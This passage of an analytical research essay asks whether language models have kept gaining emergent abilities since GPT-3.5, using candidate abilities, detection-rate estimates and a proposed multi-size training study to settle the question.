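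In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that recent models do benefit from either filler or a prompt that repeats the problem. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a written chain of thought) describes the gain from repetition as substantial. One plausible reason is that these models read from left to right, so they process the beginning of a problem before they have seen the question at the end. When they read a second copy, they can use all of the first.

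This fits the definition of emergence better than many more impressive abilities do. Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries and found no benefit, so anyone extending those results would have predicted none in later models. Developers also have no obvious reason to train a model to do better when a problem appears twice.

However, the published GPT-3.5 results are for filler, not repeated problems, and repetition may help in a different way. The early models may also have been too weak at mathematics for a benefit to be visible. Suppose repetition always multiplies a model's success rate by 1.1. A model that solves half of 500 problems would improve by five percentage points, but one that solves 5% of them would improve by only half a point, about half the standard error.

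Other measurements suggest that the underlying skill grew gradually. Redwood Research estimates that, without written working, Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of solving a competition problem that takes a typical participant 3.5 minutes. It finds that this time has doubled every nine months. If the same trend held back to the launch of ChatGPT, three years before Opus 4.5, the figure would have been about 13 seconds, too short for almost any competition problem. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so these numbers are rough.

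Testing older and newer models on the same questions, with and without repeating each problem, would settle much of this, as long as some questions are easy enough for the older models. If the older models solved a fair share of those questions but gained nothing from repetition, the ability to benefit from it would be new and hard to explain by gradual improvement.

### Verdicts on the candidates

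Each verdict depends on whether GPT-3.5 lacked the ability and whether anyone could have predicted it. The table also records whether developers trained the model for it.

| Candidate | Did GPT-3.5 lack it? | Was it predictable? | Did developers train for it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Almost certainly | Unknown | Probably, at least in part | New, but cannot be told whether it was emergent |
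| Learning ARC-AGI-3 games | Almost certainly | The test's designers expected less, but made no numerical forecast | Unknown | Strong candidate |
| Solving FrontierMath Tier 4 problems | Almost certainly | Unknown | Yes, for mathematics in general | New, but cannot be told whether it was emergent |
| Finishing the 32-step network attack | Almost certainly | Related results exceeded AISI's trend by an unknown amount | Not explicitly, according to Anthropic | Strong candidate |
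| Noticing a test | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not | Cannot be told |
| Reporting injected concepts | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not | Cannot be told |
| Benefiting from a repeated problem | Probably, since filler did not help it | Earlier results suggested no benefit | Apparently not | Good candidate for a small ability, if the same test on old and new models confirms it |

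## Estimating how often new abilities appear when many go unseen

Two strong candidates in almost four years are far fewer than the 22 specific abilities and techniques that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022, but researchers made the two counts under very different conditions. The count could have fallen because models acquired fewer abilities or because people noticed a smaller share of them. Estimating how often new abilities appear therefore requires some idea of how many go unseen.

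### Why later jumps are easier to miss

Wei and colleagues studied 36 models from six families and knew the training compute of each. LaMDA alone came in 13 sizes, from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. Frontier developers now seldom publish such a range of sizes. An outsider who can test only a company's newest model and its predecessor has just two data points, usually far apart in capability.

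Compute figures have also become scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall reflects stricter measures and a different set of companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, though it was still among the three most open companies.

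Epoch AI fills some of the gaps in compute data with estimates. If a developer reveals nothing useful, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of models whose compute it knows, works out how much compute would explain the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median over several benchmarks. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

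These estimates are reasonable for tracking the industry, but using them to look for emergence would be circular. If a model suddenly got better without much more compute, the method would greatly overestimate its compute, and the jump would disappear from the graph. The reverse may have happened with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which seems to come from benchmark scores, is only three times its figure for GPT-4, while Ruthenis assumed a factor of ten. A model that performed worse than expected for its size would get a low estimate like this. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

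The tests have changed too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had a high or very high level of saturation, which means that the benchmark no longer separates the best models. They measure saturation as

*S* = *e*^(−*R*²)

where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. They also replace the number of questions with its square root, so that very large tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. The formula treats the test as if it had 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points and a saturation of 0.41. With all 10,000 questions counted, the standard error is 0.42 points and the saturation is practically zero.

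The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their order hardly changed. The formula also gives a high value when the best models all have similar low scores, and a test like that could still show a jump. More importantly, Akhtar and colleagues had to leave out BIG-bench because its leaderboard wasn't up to date. BIG-bench supplied about half of the 137 abilities in Wei's list, and no comparable set of results exists for newer models.

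A flawed test can also make scores level off. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was a standard test of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised against using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI checked the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that wrote correct code for every problem, without having seen the expected solutions, might score no more than 84%. The slow rise in scores was therefore weak evidence about the models' ability, and a sudden improvement in their coding would barely have shown.

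Retiring a test like this is sensible, but it interrupts the record of results, because the replacement has new questions and usually no results for old models. Most replacements also target failures that people already know about. Wei pointed out in 2023 that nobody has tested every possible task, so nobody knows the full range of abilities that have emerged. The count therefore misses any ability that no one thinks to test, even if it appears suddenly.

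### Why the early count may be too high

In 2022, researchers were looking for jumps. Two of the paper's authors sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and marked 67 as emergent. They kept only tasks they both felt confident about, but acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. One of the 67, a test of logical arguments, has just 32 questions. If a model gets about half of them right, its score has a standard error of nine percentage points, so a modest rise could easily be due to chance.

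The way a test is built can also produce jumps. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. GPT-3 models of every size then scored no better than chance, partly because of this selection. The largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above chance, and "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes TruthfulQA in its table of emergent abilities. The same paper's list of BIG-bench tasks puts TruthfulQA among those where models beat chance but scale makes no difference. The two entries cover different models, and anyone counting abilities has to choose between them.

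Several of the 22 rows also overlap. Three are for MMLU, one each for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla. Two are for addition and subtraction with different numbers of digits. Six are for chain-of-thought prompting or techniques built on it, such as sampling several chains and taking the most common answer. Merging each group into one row leaves 14 rows.

### Working out a rate

The 22 rows span 8.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.45 orders of magnitude, so the old rate is about 4.9 abilities per order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 2.3 orders of magnitude above the top of the range, so at the old rate about 11 more abilities would have appeared. Epoch AI also finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which makes the old rate equivalent to roughly 3.5 abilities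 a year.

How surprising would it be to see none? A Poisson model describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If *λ* is the expected number of new abilities and *d* is the share that people detect, then

chance of seeing none = *e*^(−*λd*)

If *λ* = 11.4 and people detect every new ability, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 90,000. If they detect one ability in five, the chance is 10%, so seeing none would not be surprising. Seeing none would be significant at the usual 5% level only if people detected more than 26% of new abilities.

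The old count includes only abilities that were detected, so *d* is today's detection rate divided by the rate in 2022. If researchers noticed half of the new abilities in 2022 and notice a tenth today, *d* is one fifth.

| How to count the old abilities | Old count | Expected by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of seeing none if all are detected | Chance of seeing none if one in five is | Detection needed for significance |
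|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 rows | 22 | 11.4 | 1 in 90,000 | 10% | 26% |
| Overlapping rows merged | 14 | 7.2 | 1 in 1,400 | 23% | 41% |
| Merged, with half then discarded as effects of scoring or training data | 7 | 3.6 | 1 in 37 | 48% | 83% |
| All rows except the earliest | 21 | 21.2 | under 1 in a billion | 1.5% | 14% |

The rate depends heavily on one entry. In the last row, leaving out the earliest entry, eight-digit addition with written-out working, halves the range and nearly doubles the rate, because the next entry comes more than two orders of magnitude later. The third row lowers the rate by counting only half of the entries. That share is only an illustration, since nobody has applied the tests for scoring, training data and prompting to all 22.

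The assumption of a constant rate doesn't fit the old data well. Five of the 22 rows fall between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, 15 between 10²³ and 10²⁴, and only one above that. Most of the largest models of the time were between 10²³ and 10²⁴, which probably explains much of the cluster. The largest GPT-3 model used 14 times as much compute as the next largest, so an ability that would first appear anywhere between them is recorded at the larger model's compute.

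The old rate is also uncertain. If each of the 22 abilities were equally likely to appear anywhere in the whole 6.75 orders of magnitude, the chance of all of them appearing in the first 4.45 would be 0.659²², or about 1 in 9,600. That is a better figure than 1 in 90,000, which treats the old rate as certain. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the detection rate needed for significance only slightly, to 28%. Errors in the compute estimates matter less. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by a factor of 2.2, the expected number of new abilities would change by 1.7. Clustering matters more, because long gaps are more likely when abilities arrive in groups. Merging the overlapping rows only partly corrects for this.

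A detection rate below 26% is quite plausible. An emergent ability is counted only if someone tests for it, has results from weaker models to compare with, and checks whether the jump could have been predicted from those results. If each of these happens 60% of the time, only 22% of new abilities are counted. These percentages are invented, and the true figure could be much higher or lower, but they show how three ordinary gaps in the evidence can make it unsurprising that no new abilities have been recorded.

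The list may instead contain two abilities, if the two strong candidates count. We would expect to find two if new abilities still appeared at the same rate and 18% were detected, or if all were detected and the rate had fallen by 82%. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right. Both candidates also come from 2026 models whose compute is unknown, so they may lie beyond the range of compute used in the calculation.

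### A rate for a fixed list of tasks

BIG-bench allows a better estimate because everyone used the same tasks. On 70 of them, every model tested before the largest PaLM had scored at chance. The largest PaLM, with 8.7 times the compute of the next-largest PaLM, beat chance on 25 of the 70. If the same share of the remaining tasks had risen above chance with each further 8.7-fold increase in compute, models would have beaten chance on about 30 of the other 45 by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

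Anyone with access to recent models could check this prediction. Performance has certainly risen on at least one of the 45 tasks, the original collection of ARC puzzles, which reasoning models now do well on. Many of the others involve code, long texts or several steps, which developers have worked hard on since. A full check would show how many of the tasks later models can do, and comparing that number with 30 would be fairer than comparing two lists compiled in different ways. But the old questions are public, so testers would have to write new ones. They would also need models of intermediate size to find out which rises were predictable.

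### A study that could settle the question

The best comparison would count abilities the same way on both sides of GPT-3.5. It would need a series of models whose training compute ranges from well below PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to well above it. Eleven models, each trained with three times the compute of the one before, would run from about 8.5 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The sixth would be close to PaLM, with five models below it and five above.

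This takes less extra compute than it sounds for a developer that already has the largest model. The ten smaller sizes together need only half as much compute as the largest (one third plus one ninth and so on). Training the eight smallest with ten random seeds each, and the next two once, would take about as much compute as training the largest model did. The top three sizes would still have one run each, so a jump there would be weaker evidence than one at a smaller size.

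The study would then work as follows.

1. Before anyone looks at model scores, the organizers draw 100 tasks at random from a broad list, keeping only tasks on which the smallest model does no better than chance. Choosing tasks because current models fail them would repeat the problem with TruthfulQA.
2. They write at least 2,000 new questions per task and keep them private. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign that private tests stay useful for longer, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, and privacy does at least prevent copying.
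3. They test every model as it is, and again after fine-tuning it on the same examples of each task. An ability counts as absent only if the model fails both times.
4. They record a continuous score and a strict one, such as exact match, for each run.
5. At each step up the ladder, forecasters see all the results for smaller models. They publish, for each task, a strict score that they think the next size has only a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding. A task counts as an emergent ability if it was at chance before and then exceeds that score.

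The forecasters should work on each task separately. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that common ways of condensing many benchmarks into a few capability scores largely measure model size. Such scores could hide the jumps the study is meant to detect.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 tasks jump unexpectedly in the five lower steps, and the other 80 still score at chance at PaLM's level. If the forecasts are well calibrated, luck alone would produce about two more surprises among those 80 over the five upper steps.

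| Claim | Result in the upper five steps that would refute it |
|---|---|
| No emergent abilities appear beyond GPT-3.5's level | Seven or more of the 80 tasks jump unexpectedly, which luck would produce about once in 220 studies |
| They appear as often per order of magnitude as before | Seven or fewer of the 80 do, which is significantly below the earlier 20 in 100 |

A count of exactly seven would refute both claims, because emergent abilities can become rarer without stopping. If few tasks jumped in the lower half either, the study would instead cast doubt on the 2022 catalogue and on whether emergent abilities were ever common.

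These thresholds assume that surprises on different tasks are independent. One unusually good training run could improve many tasks at once, so the organizers should use the lower half of the ladder, where each size has ten runs, to check how often forecasts for several tasks fail at once. They should also agree on the forecasting method in advance. The study doesn't test whether models have gained a new kind of ability, since a random list of tasks may not include a task that requires one.

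### What outsiders can do now

Researchers could do parts of this with open models. Epoch AI puts the three main sizes of Meta's Llama 3 at 7.2 × 10²³, 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest used 15 times as much compute as PaLM, and at the old rate that increase should bring nearly six new abilities. Researchers could give all three models the same fine-tuning and the same private tests. With three sizes and one run of each, they could find abilities that the smaller models lack but could hardly show that a jump was unpredictable. The Pythia series has runs with many random seeds but only small models, and Olmo 3 adds open training data.

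Before each frontier release, outsiders can also publish forecasts of how the model will score on private questions, then test it through ordinary paid access. This costs little and would have settled whether some of the recent gains were surprising. However, running the test sends the questions to the company, so each set is fully private only the first time it is used.

Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. There will be plenty of large models to test, but outsiders also need smaller ones trained in the same way, their compute figures, and permission to fine-tune them, which only developers can supply. Developers may already have many of the smaller models. OpenAI trained a series of them to predict GPT-4's performance, and giving independent testers access to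 a series like that would cost far less than training a new one. OpenAI would also have to provide GPT-3.5 itself, because a series built from other models can only approximate the level at which emergence is supposed to have stopped.
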